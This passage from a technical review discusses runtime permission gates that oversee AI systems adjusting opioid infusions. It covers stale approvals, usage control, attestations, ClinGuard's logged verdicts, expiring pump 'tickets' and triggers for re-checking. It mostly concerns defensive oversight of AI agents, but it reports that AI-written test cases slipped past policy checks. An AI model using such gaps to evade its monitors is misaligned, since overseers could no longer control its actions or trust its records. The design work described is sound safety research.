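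Another trial bears more directly on drug doses. It finished in July 2025 with 698 participants. BiotechHunter's *Multi-hospital Electronic Decision Support for Drug-associated Acute Kidney Injury* describes pharmacists who could recommend stopping a drug or changing its dose, including for drugs that the kidneys clear. The trial's results would be useful to anyone designing a gate for infusions like the one in the running case.

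### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

Clinicians override most drug alerts in health records, much as nurses override most pump warnings. A 2025 review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, gives override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%.

These override rates do not show that clinicians were wrong. The same review describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later examination found 92% of them clinically insignificant, so clinicians were right to override those. The centre then narrowed its alert criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted more of the rest. Useless alerts are dangerous because overriding becomes a habit and clinicians then miss the few alerts that matter, as *Identifying false-positive drug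 allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains.

Judging whether overrides are appropriate requires reviewing individual cases. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) did this for kidney-related alerts. Sonoda reports that prescribers overrode 78.2% of the 4,120 alerts, and that only 85 of the 289 overrides reviewed (29.4%) were appropriate. So most of the reviewed overrides were inappropriate even though the override rate was below the median for interaction alerts. The study covered just 35 prescribers and only outpatients, so the figure may not hold on a hospital ward.

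A common reason for an appropriate override was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Clinicians rely heavily on this history. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 painkiller alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before, and about 4% when the patient had not.

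Past tolerance of a continuing treatment can be misleading. At 14:00 the patient in the running case has tolerated the opioid for six hours, but for most of that time the kidneys cleared it twice as fast as they do now. A clinician who sees an alert that says only "opioid, poor kidney function" may respond that the patient is doing fine. A more useful alert would show that creatinine has doubled since the order and that the drug level will keep rising for many hours at the present rate.

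Making the right response easy also helps. Sonoda describes order-entry software that automatically filled in doses adjusted for kidney function, and prescribers accepted 96% of its 44,267 recommendations. Some prescribers may have accepted doses without paying attention, so a gate that relies on this method needs occasional checks that the suggested doses are right.

### The order stays active until someone responds

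The infusion continues until a person changes the order, whatever an alert displays. A good argument for this is that the doctor may know that the patient is in severe pain, that the creatinine sample was faulty or that the team has already planned a lower dose. ELAIA-2 also shows that a simple rule would be unreliable, since doctors stopped the blood-pressure drugs more often and patients were no better off. Software that cancelled those orders automatically would have overruled many reasonable decisions.

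The opposing argument is that harm can continue while nobody is exercising judgement. In ELAIA-2, 39% of patients in the alert group had none of the listed drugs stopped within 24 hours. Some of their doctors had presumably considered the alert and decided to continue, while others may never have thought about it. The active order looks the same in both cases. In the study by Rind and colleagues, doctors without alerts took 21.6 hours longer to act. If the opioid infusion ran unchanged for that long after 14:00, the drug level would reach about 190% of the intended level.

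There is a strong case for deferring to a clinician who has seen the new result and chosen to continue, but that is no reason to treat a missing reply as that choice. A gate could prompt the doctor to confirm or change the infusion by a set time, and record the answer and the reason for it. The doctor would keep the final say, but the treatment would no longer continue by default if they did not reply.

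Requiring answers would take staff time, and the deaths in ELAIA-1 are a reason for caution. It makes most sense for drugs that can cause serious harm within hours, and for results that contradict something the original approval relied on. In the running example, the gate can detect such a contradiction at 14:00 only if somebody recorded at the start of the infusion that the doctor was relying on a normal creatinine.

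## Recording what a permission depends on

When the 14:00 result shows that creatinine has doubled, the gate has to determine whether this undermines the decision to run the infusion. The doctor's order doesn't help much because it lists the drug and the rate but not the facts that made the rate seem safe.

A gate that stores the creatinine value behind each approval can check whether a patient's creatinine has changed since then, which a simpler gate with a fixed limit cannot do. Suppose the limit is 130 micromoles per litre and three patients are on the same opioid. The first has had a creatinine of 140 for years, and her doctor chose a low rate to suit it. The second had 70 this morning and now has 140. The third has gone from 55 to 110. The fixed limit would flag the first two patients, although the first patient's doctor has already allowed for her kidneys, and would miss the third,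 whose clearance has roughly halved.

In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, Zheng, Chua and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from database research. They argue that a rule against standard doses of kidney-cleared drugs has to link the order to the patient's latest laboratory result, because a check against one fixed value isn't enough. They have proposed this system but not built it.

### The approval stays, the permission goes

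A doctor approved the infusion at 08:00 for reasons that were sound then, and the new result doesn't change that. The gate should withdraw only the permission and keep the approval on record for later investigators. The two need separate entries, because with a single entry the gate would have to either erase the doctor's decision or keep treating it as current.

The approval also has to come from someone entitled to give it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a junior insurance underwriter whose software access lets them approve a large policy, although company rules reserve that decision for a senior colleague. Similarly, a hospital's software may let any doctor order high-dose opioids even if the hospital wants its pain team to approve those doses. So the gate needs to record who approved the treatment and check that the rules allow that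 person to approve it.

### Four steps in an insurance claim

Bhadane and colleagues designed their system for business decisions such as claims, loans and payments. In their main example, an AI agent may approve claims below $5,000 by itself, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which requires a senior reviewer. Their controller, which does the job of a gate, works like this:

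1. It logs every input to the decision, including the amount, the $5,000 rule and its version, the agent's authority and any deadline.
2. When the new estimate enters the log, the controller finds that the amount was one of those inputs and marks the permission stale. An event that touches none of the inputs leaves the permission in force.
3. It decides again on the current facts. Here it holds the payment and sends the claim to a senior reviewer.
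4. Immediately before any payment, the software that sends the money checks that the permission is still current. The system has to treat this check and the payment as one step, so that no new fact can slip in between them.

A stale permission stays stale even if the old value returns. Suppose the 14:00 blood sample was faulty and a repeat test at 15:00 shows normal creatinine. The gate would still have to issue a new permission instead of reinstating the old one. This adds a little work, but it ensures that the new decision is based on both results.

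The controller also keeps facts separate from an AI system's statements about them. In the underwriting example, an agent summarizes three recorded problems as "one material issue", and the log keeps all three alongside the summary. On a ward, an AI-written note that kidney function is "stable" shouldn't replace the creatinine values, because a gate can't compare a new value with the word "stable".

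The decision follows fixed rules and does not use an AI model, so the same inputs always produce the same answer and an investigator can replay the decision months later.

### The 42-case replay

Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 hand-written cases, 27 with specified failures and 15 without. They used scripts in place of AI agents and did not run the design in a real business. Later events invalidated 15 approvals. The controller identified all 15 and held 14 of the affected actions before they went out. In the remaining case, the facts changed after the action had gone out but before it took full effect, so the system could only compensate for the result.

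The system they compared it with caught none of the 15, as expected, because they had set it up to decide once and never check again. They acknowledge that software that re-applied the current rules just before each payment could catch many of the same changes. It would certainly catch the $7,200 claim. They did not test against such software, so the replay shows that the design behaves as specified, but not how much the stored history adds to a good last-minute check.

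The design also referred more decisions to people, sending 14 of 43 proposed actions to a human, compared with 5 for the simpler system. It needlessly held one of the 15 sound cases because the amount had changed, even though the new amount was within the same limit. Failures were deliberately common in these cases, so the rates are a poor guide to what would happen on a ward. But hospital staff already override most alerts, and they would probably stop paying attention to a gate that nearly tripled the requests for review.

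### When the action is already under way

A payment happens once, so a check just before it covers the whole action. The infusion passes the same check at 08:00 and then runs for hours without another. The closest case in the replay is the compensated one, where the final check came too early to help. Compensation can work for money, but it can't remove an opioid that is already in the blood.

A designer could split the infusion into one-hour actions, and the pump would need a new permission for each. The check would then repeat, but any refusal would stop the drug, which isn't always safe.

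Computer scientists worked out the logic of checking during use more than twenty years ago. Ordinary access control checks whether someone may open a file, then lets them keep using it without further checks. Usage control, which Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, set out in 2004, can also check while the use continues and revoke the right partway through. Two of its rules are:

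allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ not onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

Here s is the user, o is the thing in use, r is the right to use it, and ATT is the recorded facts about each. Under the first rule, use can start only if preA, the check before use, passes, although other rules may still forbid it. Under the second, failing onA, the check during use, is enough to end the use. For the infusion, the AI system would be the user, and the recorded facts would include the patient's creatinine.

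Park and Sandhu also include obligations, which someone must keep fulfilling, and conditions, which concern the surroundings. On a ward, an obligation might be that a nurse counts the patient's breaths every hour, and a condition might be that the network link to the pump is working. In their model, using a permission can change the facts it depends on, as when each e-book reduces a reader's prepaid credit. Similarly, the total dose delivered rises as the pump runs, so the gate has to keep updating it.

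The model leaves implementers to decide how often to check, how to enforce the result and where to get trustworthy, up-to-date values. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) describes a later version, UCON+, which adds continuous monitoring so that a changed fact triggers a new decision. Many of Park and Sandhu's examples are digital goods such as music and e-books, where stopping does no physical harm. For an infusion, a gate can use the ongoing check without the automatic stop.

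A running treatment also receives new commands, and some may arrive late, like the outdated programming requests in BD's pump software. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) addresses this by numbering each version of an AI agent's authority. If an order issued under version 41 is still waiting when new evidence narrows that authority, the version becomes 42 and the system rejects the order. A pump could likewise refuse a rate change with an old version number. It would have to compare the numbers when it acts because, as *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) points out, a correctly formed record doesn't prove that the facts behind it are still current. Shajari tested the method only in simulated trading.

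### Signed statements for prescribing

Three other designs from 2026 use medical examples, but none of them has controlled a real treatment.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a design in which an AI system cannot carry out high-risk actions itself. To prescribe a controlled drug, for example, the system first declares what it intends to do and receives an identifier for that one request. It then collects signed statements, called attestations, from independent sources, such as confirmation that a drug-interaction check found no problem or that the prescriber's licence is valid. Each attestation includes the identifier and an expiry time. A central hub rejects the request if a signature is false, an attestation is missing or out of date, or the identifier belongs to another request. If the request passes these checks, the hub applies the prescribing rules.

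Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof-of-concept program. The prescribing case is a worked example with sample rules, and the paper reports no trial of it with patients or prescribers.

Signed facts are useful for a gate because the AI system can't invent them without the laboratory's signing key, which it doesn't hold. But a signature proves only who made a statement. If the laboratory mixes up two blood samples, it will sign the wrong creatinine value. A fact can also change after the source signs it, and the expiry time only limits how long the outdated fact is accepted. The hub does all its checks before the action starts, so an infusion would need new attestations while it runs.

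### Approvals that depend on exact versions

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a "runtime assurance contract", a set of rules for when an AI agent may act. An approval covers only the versions of the patient context, rules, software, inputs and output that the reviewer saw, and it lapses if any of them changes before the action. A failed or unknown result on any mandatory check blocks the action, even if other scores are good. For example, if an agent prepares a medication order from an outdated medicines list, the system makes it refresh the list and then sends the order to a clinician.

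The medication order is only an illustration, and Zabolotnii's tests concern software development. In 18 hand-written sequences of events, a working model of the contract made the intended decision every time, while a variant that kept accepting old approvals after the context or rules had changed did so in 13. This supports tying approvals to versions, though Zabolotnii chose both the sequences and the right answers. In another test of 72 attempted actions, the contract and a separately written system with the same capabilities both matched every label that two AI judges had assigned. The benefit therefore seems to come from keeping track of what changed, which other designs can do equally well.

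Including the software version matters for an AI system that adjusts doses. If the hospital updates the system at noon, the doctor's approval at 08:00 covered a different controller, even if the patient hasn't changed.

### ClinGuard's logged verdicts

ClinGuard, from Duke University, is the most developed of the three. It supervises AI agents that coordinate care, for example by arranging a place in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes five groups of rule-based checks, covering access rights, sources of evidence, policy, completeness, and risk and accountability. After running these checks, the system approves the agent's proposal, sends it back for revision, or blocks it and alerts a person. It logs each verdict with the rule versions and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the patient data behind the proposal. Each log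 entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, which makes later tampering detectable.

The team built the checks, the decision records and the log, and ran them on past hospital records. They wrote detailed rules only for nursing-facility placement. They have specified but not built the link that would write actions into a commercial health record, and they plan a trial at Duke but have not yet run it.

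A bench test of ClinGuard used proposals with five kinds of inserted fault, including out-of-date patient data. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faulty proposals for synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 based on past hospital records. It caught almost all the out-of-date data in the synthetic set. However, the team derived the faults from the checks themselves. No proposal reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the test provides little evidence about whether ClinGuard would let safe actions through. The supervision steps took about a tenth of a second, so computing time is unlikely to limit how often a gate can re-check.

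Two of ClinGuard's features would need changing for an infusion. It checks a proposal against a frozen snapshot of the patient's data, which suits an investigation but not a re-check at 14:00. The gate also needs the stored values, not just their hash, because a changed hash doesn't show whether creatinine rose from 75 to 76 or doubled. And if ClinGuard can't reach its own supervising software or write to its log, it authorises no change. That is cautious for a new referral, but it would leave a running infusion going and block a reduction in its rate.

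### The permission for the 14:00 infusion

The doctor in the running case approves the infusion at 08:00, and the gate issues a permission. With invented values, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry at 08:00 | Why the gate stores it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Hospital number and pump number | To stop a permission for one patient from releasing a drug to another |
| Drug | The opioid, at 1 mg per ml | A bag of another strength would change the dose |
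| Rate range | 3 to 8 mg an hour | The AI system may adjust the rate only within it |
| Creatinine | 75 micromoles per litre, blood taken at 06:30; acceptable up to 100 | The kidneys clear this drug |
| Other sedatives | None, according to the medicines list at 07:50 | They add to the drug's effect on breathing |
| Responsible clinician | Day doctor until 20:00, then night doctor | The gate has to know whom to ask |
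| Versions | Infusion rules 12, AI system 3.1 | The doctor approved the use of these versions |
| Expiry | 16:00 | To force a new decision even if no listed fact changes |

The entry for other sedatives is "none" because a blank could mean that nobody checked. If a night doctor prescribes a sleeping tablet, the gate can detect that "none" is no longer true.

Creatinine varies slightly between tests, so if any change made the permission stale, a result of 77 would cause a needless hold like the one in the replay. The permission therefore stores an acceptable range as well as the value. The range should stay fixed until someone makes a new decision. If the gate compared each result only with the previous one, kidney function could decline a long way in small steps without making the permission stale. A pump's rate-change alert has the same weakness.

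At 14:00 the laboratory reports a creatinine of 150. The gate searches for permissions that list this patient's creatinine and finds the one for the infusion. Because 150 is outside the range, the gate marks the permission stale and applies the infusion rules to the new value. It can then notify the day doctor that the creatinine was 75 when she approved the rate and has since doubled. Meanwhile, the pump follows whatever fallback the hospital has chosen for this drug.

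Doctors are unlikely to complete such a form for every infusion, and they shouldn't have to. The gate can fill in most of it from the order and the health record, using a list of relevant facts that pharmacists have prepared for each drug. The doctor would add only what is unusual about the patient, such as a reason for accepting a higher dose than normal.

### Facts that nobody listed

The main weakness of this approach is that a fact can make a permission stale only if someone listed that fact. Suppose that at 11:00 a nurse records that the patient has sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Sleep apnoea makes opioids more dangerous, but the permission above has no entry for it, so the gate leaves the permission in force. Staff may feel reassured because the gate shows a current permission. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their design.

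A permission can also miss a change in a fact it depends on indirectly. For example, a rule might use the patient's estimated kidney function, which software calculates from creatinine. If the permission lists only the estimate and nobody recalculates it, a new creatinine result won't affect the permission. Shajari proposes storing these dependencies as a map so that the system can trace a change in one fact to everything that depends on it, though somebody still has to enter the dependencies.

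Zabolotnii's coding tests suggest how large the gaps can be. After Zabolotnii repaired the checks, they stopped all 87 faulty changes in the original test set. An AI model that had seen only the policy and a public description of the checks then wrote new cases, and 35 of its 79 faulty changes got through. Excluding changes the checks were never meant to catch and errors in the test setup, 16 of 62 still got through. A well-tuned scoring system that used the same checks let through the same cases, so combining the results better would not have helped. Hospitals should therefore ask people who didn't write the list of relevant facts to look for what is missing from it.

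Bhadane and colleagues tested a controller that treated every change in the record as relevant, using five cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each. It made 74 new decisions and withdrew five permissions unnecessarily, while the version with a list of relevant facts made no new decisions and withdrew none unnecessarily. A hospital patient's record changes all day, so a gate that reacted to every change would soon add to alert fatigue.

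A longer list for the most dangerous drugs is a reasonable compromise. Monitoring the patient's breathing also helps, because it can reveal trouble from causes that nobody listed, although the warning may come late. The expiry time helps catch some of the problems that these measures miss. In the sleep apnoea example, the permission expires at 16:00 even though no listed fact has changed, and a doctor who reads the notes before renewing it may see the nurse's entry.

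## Setting how long a permission lasts

The permission for the opioid infusion in the running case expires at 16:00, eight hours after the pump started. A designer needs a reason to choose eight hours rather than one or twenty. If a permission lasts too long, the drug can reach a dangerous level while the permission is still valid. If it expires too soon, staff spend their time renewing it, and a brief network fault can cut off a patient's pain relief.

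Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania worked on opioid pumps that patients partly control. They wanted a computer to stop the pump when a patient's breathing failed, but found that a stop command alone was not enough.

### An oximeter that can stop the pump

In patient-controlled analgesia, a pump delivers an opioid at a low steady rate, and the patient presses a button for an extra dose, called a bolus. The pump limits the number of doses, but patients can still receive too much. *A Safety Argument Strategy for PCA Closed-Loop Systems* (Feng, King and colleagues, 2014) lists some of the causes: a wrongly programmed pump, a drug of the wrong concentration, a limit set too high for the patient, and someone else pressing the button.

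The Pennsylvania system adds a pulse oximeter, a sensor that clips to the finger and measures heart rate and blood oxygen saturation. The oximeter sends its readings over a network to a program called the supervisor. The supervisor does part of a gate's job, since it can order the pump to stop but doesn't choose the dose.

Stopping a pump helps only if it happens soon enough. The slides *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS* (Mangharam and Pappas, 2012) divide the patient's condition into safe, alarming and critical regions, and define t_crit as the shortest time a patient can spend in the alarming region before becoming critical. The pump stops in time if all the worst-case delays in the loop add up to no more than t_crit.

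| Source of delay | Worst case, in seconds |
|---|---|
| Oximeter | 1 |
| Network | 0.5 |
| Supervisor | 0.2 |
| Pump handling the command | 0.1 |
| Pump coming to a stop | 2 |
| Drug taking effect in the patient | 10 |

The equipment accounts for 3.8 seconds. The last row comes from another version of Mangharam and Pappas's slides and brings the total to 13.8 seconds. Most of the delay occurs in the patient's body, so faster electronics would barely shorten it.

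A hospital that buys its oximeter, pump and network from different companies has to divide such a budget between them. *Specification and Verification of Timing Properties in Interoperable Medical Systems* (Zarneshan, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2022) describes how. Suppose a reading is valid for 10 seconds, the oximeter may take up to 1 second to send it, and it must still be valid for 7 seconds when it reaches the supervisor. The network then has at most 2 seconds to deliver it. Each company can test its own part against its own limit, and the hospital has to check that its network meets the 2-second limit.

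### What the engineers proved

In *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems* (2012), Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues checked the design in two stages. They first used a detailed simulation to follow the drug through a model patient and supply timings for a simpler model. They then examined the simpler model with a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events a model allows. The slides list three properties the team verified: the patient never enters the critical region, the pump stops if the patient enters the alarming region, and low oxygen saturation eventually recovers.

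*Linking abstract analysis to concrete design*, by Murugesan, Sokolsky and colleagues, proves that the pump will eventually stop once saturation falls below 90%. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the proof is useful only alongside a delay budget. The paper also proves that the patient recovers, provided that no caregiver restarts the pump while the patient is in danger.

A proof also covers only what the model includes. In a related project on a generic opioid pump, Lee, Sokolsky and colleagues could verify only 20 of 97 safety requirements on their model (*Challenges and Research Directions in Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2012). Most of the others were too vague or concerned functions the model left out.

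### The lost stop command

Arney, Pajic and colleagues (2010), in *Toward Patient Safety in Closed-Loop Medical Device Systems*, tested a simple controller from earlier research and showed that it did not guarantee the patient's safety under certain failures. In one failure described in the slides, the patient's oxygen falls and the supervisor sends a stop command, but the network loses it. The pump keeps running because it is built to run until a message stops it.

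The engineers reversed this arrangement. The supervisor now gives the pump permission to run for a set period, and the pump stops by itself when the period ends unless a new permission has arrived. A lost message can then only stop the drug too early. The pump also stops if the oximeter clip falls off and the supervisor has no readings on which to base another permission.

According to Lee and colleagues, the controller calculates how long a permission lasts while the system is running, using the difference between the patient's current drug level and the safety limit. A patient close to the limit gets a short permission. They also mention that the controller could set a maximum dose instead of a time.

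Feng and colleagues call the time-limited permission a "ticket". In their design, a ticket can't make the pump start or speed up. The pump runs at the rate the caregiver programmed or not at all, so even a wrong ticket causes no more overdose than an ordinary pump would. A gate for an AI system should also ensure that a faulty permission can never raise a dose.

This reassurance assumes that staff behave as they did before. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that caregivers may check the patient less often or give more aggressive treatment because they expect the system to correct itself. They propose training and an alarm for when the system fails. The alarm is more convincing, because months of seeing the system work can weaken the effect of training.

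### Calculating the longest safe time

With the single-compartment model used earlier, a designer can work out the permitted time from one formula, provided that the infusion rate and clearance stay constant. The symbols are:

- C0, the drug level when the permission starts
- Css, the steady level that the present rate would eventually produce
- Cmax, the highest level the hospital will accept
- k, the removal rate per hour, which is 0.693 ÷ half-life
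- t, the time in hours
- C(t), the drug level after time t

The gap between the present level and the steady level shrinks by the same fraction every hour:

C(t) = Css − (Css − C0) × e^(−kt)

The longest safe time is the moment when C(t) reaches Cmax. Replacing C(t) with Cmax and solving for t gives:

t = (1/k) × ln((Css − C0) ÷ (Css − Cmax))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the formula applies when C0 < Cmax < Css. If the level is already at Cmax, the time is zero and the gate should not permit this rate.

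If Css is at or below Cmax, the level never rises past the limit, and the formula has no valid answer. The permission still needs an expiry, because clearance can change. In the running case, suppose the limit is 120% of the intended level. With healthy kidneys the level settles at 100%, so the calculation at 08:00 gives no expiry. But the gate can repeat the calculation assuming that clearance halves just after the infusion starts. Css is then 200%, the half-life is six hours, and the level reaches 120% after about 7 hours 56 minutes, so an expiry at 16:00 is about right for this patient, though four minutes late.

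Permissions have to be much shorter when the pump is running fast. Suppose the AI system has temporarily raised the rate to relieve severe pain quickly. Suppose also that the opioid has a half-life of two hours, and that C0 is 10, Css is 40 and Cmax is 20, in arbitrary units. Then k is 0.347, and t is ln(30 ÷ 20) ÷ 0.347, or about 70 minutes. If clearance has halved, Css becomes 80 and the half-life becomes four hours, so t falls to ln(70 ÷ 60) ÷ 0.173, or about 53 minutes.

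| Situation | Time until the level reaches 20 |
|---|---|
| Normal clearance | 70 minutes |
| Clearance halved | 53 minutes |
| No clearance at all | 43 minutes |
| Clearance halved, and the AI system raises the rate by a third | 38 minutes |

Halving the clearance shortens the permission by only 17 minutes because the pump delivers the drug at the same rate either way, and the body removes little of it while the level is low. Even with no clearance, the permission would last 43 minutes. A gate without a recent creatinine result could use that limit, which is less than half an hour shorter than the permission for a healthy patient.

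The last row matters more for an AI system. If the permission lets the system change the rate, the gate has to calculate the time from the highest rate allowed, not the current one. A dose cap avoids this problem because a faster rate only uses up the permitted dose sooner. If the gate permits only enough drug to raise the level by 10 units, the level can't pass 20 in this model, regardless of kidney function or the rate the AI system sets.

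The gate should also allow for bolus doses. If the patient can request a dose that adds 3 units at once, the worst time for that dose is just before the permission expires. The gate should therefore calculate with 17 instead of 20, which cuts the 53 minutes to about 36.

### Subtracting the delays

The 53 minutes start at the moment the level was 10. Suppose the estimate of the level is five minutes old, the gate takes a minute to decide, the message takes up to two minutes and the pump needs a minute to stop. These add up to nine minutes, so the permission should last no more than 44 minutes.

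The message delay matters because a pump instructed to run for 44 minutes starts timing when the message arrives, so a late message extends the infusion. If the permission instead expires at a set clock time, a delay doesn't have this effect, but the gate's and pump's clocks must agree.

The drug's effect can also keep growing after the pump has stopped. Opioids slow breathing by acting on the brain, and they take time to get there from the blood. If the blood level is 20 and the brain level is 16 when the pump stops, the brain level keeps rising until the two meet somewhere in between.

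Because of this lag, if a supervisor stops the pump only after oxygen falls, the drug's effect will keep increasing for a while. A limit on the drug's blood level (Cmax) allows for the lag better, as long as the hospital chooses a Cmax that would also be safe in the brain.

### Checking by the clock, by event, or both

A gate can re-check at fixed intervals or whenever something relevant happens. Fixed intervals are simple and easy to test, but they delay the response to new information. With checks every four hours from 08:00, the creatinine result that arrives at 14:00 would have no effect until 16:00.

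Insulin treatment gives some evidence on long gaps between checks. Nurses traditionally measure glucose at intervals and adjust the infusion by hand. When Lee and colleagues simulated hospital guidelines for this, long gaps appeared to make glucose overshoot badly. Mangharam and Pappas also saw dangerously low glucose and large swings in some virtual patients, but they blamed rule tables that ignored differences between patients. More frequent checks would probably help, but they wouldn't correct a rule that is wrong for the patient.

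Very short intervals also have drawbacks. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of automatic blood-pressure control, notes that frequent small adjustments can be more precise but add network traffic and make the system more sensitive to brief noise in the readings.

An event-driven gate would respond to the creatinine result at 14:00 and do nothing when nothing has changed. However, it has the same weakness as the original stop command. If the link to the laboratory fails, no result arrives, and the gate does nothing, just as it would if the patient's kidneys were fine. Zarneshan and colleagues include a partial remedy, in which a receiver reports a failure if the gap between two messages exceeds a set maximum. This works for an oximeter that sends readings constantly, but not for blood tests that doctors order irregularly.

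Using both events and expiry is better than using either alone. Events let the gate react quickly to changes that are reported to it, and expiry limits the harm from changes that aren't. The expiry intervals can then be longer than if expiry were the only protection.

### Renewing before the permission runs out

If the gate sends each renewal just before expiry, one lost message stops the drug. Renewing earlier leaves time to try again. In the running case, suppose the level has settled at 100% and the limit is still 120%. If clearance halved just as the network failed, the level would take about 1 hour 56 minutes to reach the limit. The gate could issue permissions of 1 hour 45 minutes and renew them every half hour. Two renewals in a row could fail and the third would still arrive in time, so the infusion would continue through any network outage shorter than an hour.

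The gate has to recalculate the time at each renewal. In the 53-minute example, the level after ten minutes is about 12, and the formula gives another 43 minutes, so the expiry stays at the same clock time. Only a lower rate or new information about the patient can justify moving it. If the gate added another 53 minutes at every renewal, the level would eventually climb far past 20.

Renewals also need new evidence about the patient. If the only creatinine value is from 06:30, the gate can't rule out that clearance halved at 08:00, however many messages have got through since. The half-hourly renewals should therefore stop at 16:00 unless a doctor or a new test result supports continuing. This also saves staff time, because software handles the frequent renewals and a doctor is needed only for the occasional ones.

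In *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments*, Kim and colleagues describe another way to tolerate lost messages. Their supervisor sends each device a list of commands for the coming rounds. A device that misses a message carries out the next command on its list, and switches to a fail-safe mode when the list runs out. For an infusion, the commands could lower the rate in steps instead of stopping the infusion all at once. The design relies on a trustworthy supervisor, however, so a pump would need its own limits in case the list was wrong.

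### Where the calculation can fail

The formula gives an exact answer, but its inputs are uncertain. Murugesan and colleagues note that sensitivity to opioids varies widely between patients and with a patient's condition. If the safe limit for a frail patient is 15 instead of 20, the time falls from 53 minutes to 26. C0 is usually an estimate too, since bedside monitors don't measure opioid levels.

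The formula also treats the body as one compartment, while the Pennsylvania team used a three-compartment model, which tracks the drug in both blood and tissue. A drug that enters the blood first and spreads into tissue later can reach a high blood level sooner than the formula predicts. The formula also ignores active breakdown products such as morphine-6-glucuronide.

A gate can't safely experiment on a patient to find the true values for its drug model. Mangharam and Pappas point out that adaptive controllers often learn by applying extreme inputs, which is unsafe when a patient is part of the system. It is better to calculate with cautious values and also monitor breathing, because an oximeter can reveal trouble even when the drug model is wrong.

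Letting a permission expire protects the patient only if stopping the treatment is safe. When an opioid pump stops, most patients are in pain but not in immediate danger, although a sudden stop can harm those who depend on the drug. Insulin is a harder case because both high and low glucose are dangerous. Lee and colleagues conclude that simply stopping the infusion is not a safe default.

For some treatments, the interruption needs a time limit. *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, Ayoub and colleagues, 2016) describes operations in which staff paused a ventilator to keep the patient's lungs still for an X-ray. In some cases nobody restarted it, and the patient died. A gate for a ventilator should issue a short permission to pause, and the ventilator should restart automatically when that permission expires.

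## Choosing the events that trigger a re-check

Until a permission expires, the gate re-checks the infusion only when a trigger occurs. The designer has to decide which events count as triggers and how quickly the gate should respond to each.

When an event occurs, the gate can re-check at once, bring forward the next scheduled re-check, or only log the event. It should re-check at once if the event contradicts something the permission relies on, or could make the treatment dangerous before the next scheduled re-check. Bringing the next re-check forward suits events that raise the risk slowly, because the gate can then ask the doctor several questions in one call. Logging an event interrupts nobody, and the gate can still read the log at the next re-check, when several small changes may together be a reason for concern.

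An immediate re-check doesn't have to disturb anyone either, because staff need an alert only if the gate can't confirm that the infusion should continue. A designer can therefore set many events to trigger re-checks without causing as many alarms.

### Changes in the patient

A change in vital signs usually justifies an immediate re-check, because a patient whose breathing is failing may have only minutes. Vital signs are also the noisiest data on the ward, so they need the filtering rules described below.

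A nurse's note that the patient is hard to wake deserves the same urgency. Weingarten, Deljou and Sprung (2024), in *Research and clinical implications of emerging evidence*, a review from the Mayo Clinic, describe 92 malpractice claims over breathing failure after surgery. In 62% of them, nurses had recorded sleepiness beforehand. Staff are worse at spotting the breathing problem itself, partly because they tend to wake patients before examining them, which temporarily restores normal breathing.

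Laboratory results arrive less often and usually give more warning. A creatinine result outside the range stored with the permission should trigger an immediate re-check even if the patient looks well, as at 14:00 in the running case. A rise from 75 to 95 is still within the range, so the gate could instead move the next re-check earlier and request another blood test. A result of 77 needs only a log entry.

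A new sedative also calls for an immediate re-check, ideally when the doctor orders it, before the patient takes it. The list of sedatives should include gabapentinoids, a group of nerve-pain drugs, as well as sleeping tablets and tranquillisers. Doctors have given gabapentinoids after surgery to reduce the need for opioids. Weingarten and colleagues report that larger studies then linked these drugs to serious breathing depression, and that the FDA has warned about combining them with other sedating drugs.

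New allergies and diagnoses vary more in urgency. An allergy to the infused drug requires an immediate re-check, while an allergy to an unrelated antibiotic only needs logging. The sleep apnoea that a nurse recorded at 11:00 in the earlier example is harder to classify. The patient had it before the infusion began and nothing has suddenly got worse, so there is less reason to interrupt the doctor at once. But the danger grows when the patient falls asleep, so the gate should re-check within the hour instead of waiting until 16:00.

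### Dose, place and equipment

The gate can calculate when the total dose will reach a given amount and schedule a re-check for that time. Suppose the limit in the running case is 48 mg. At 6 mg an hour, the infusion reaches it at 16:00, when the permission expires anyway. If the AI system had run the pump at 8 mg an hour from the start, the re-check would move to 14:00, whereas a limit on duration alone would leave it at 16:00.

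A move to another ward can remove something the permission relies on, such as continuous monitoring. *One Year After PRODIGY*, an article from the US Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), advises putting monitors on patients as they leave the recovery area. According to Weingarten and colleagues, ward staff at the Mayo Clinic most often give naloxone, which reverses opioids, in the late afternoon and evening after surgery. Patients whose breathing had slowed in the recovery room were five times as likely to need it. The gate should therefore re-check before the patient leaves, while staff can still postpone the move.

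Staff handovers happen at known times, so a scheduled re-check is enough. It could run half an hour before the shift ends, while the doctor who knows the patient can still answer questions. Staff are busy then, so if nothing has changed, the gate could just log the new doctor's name.

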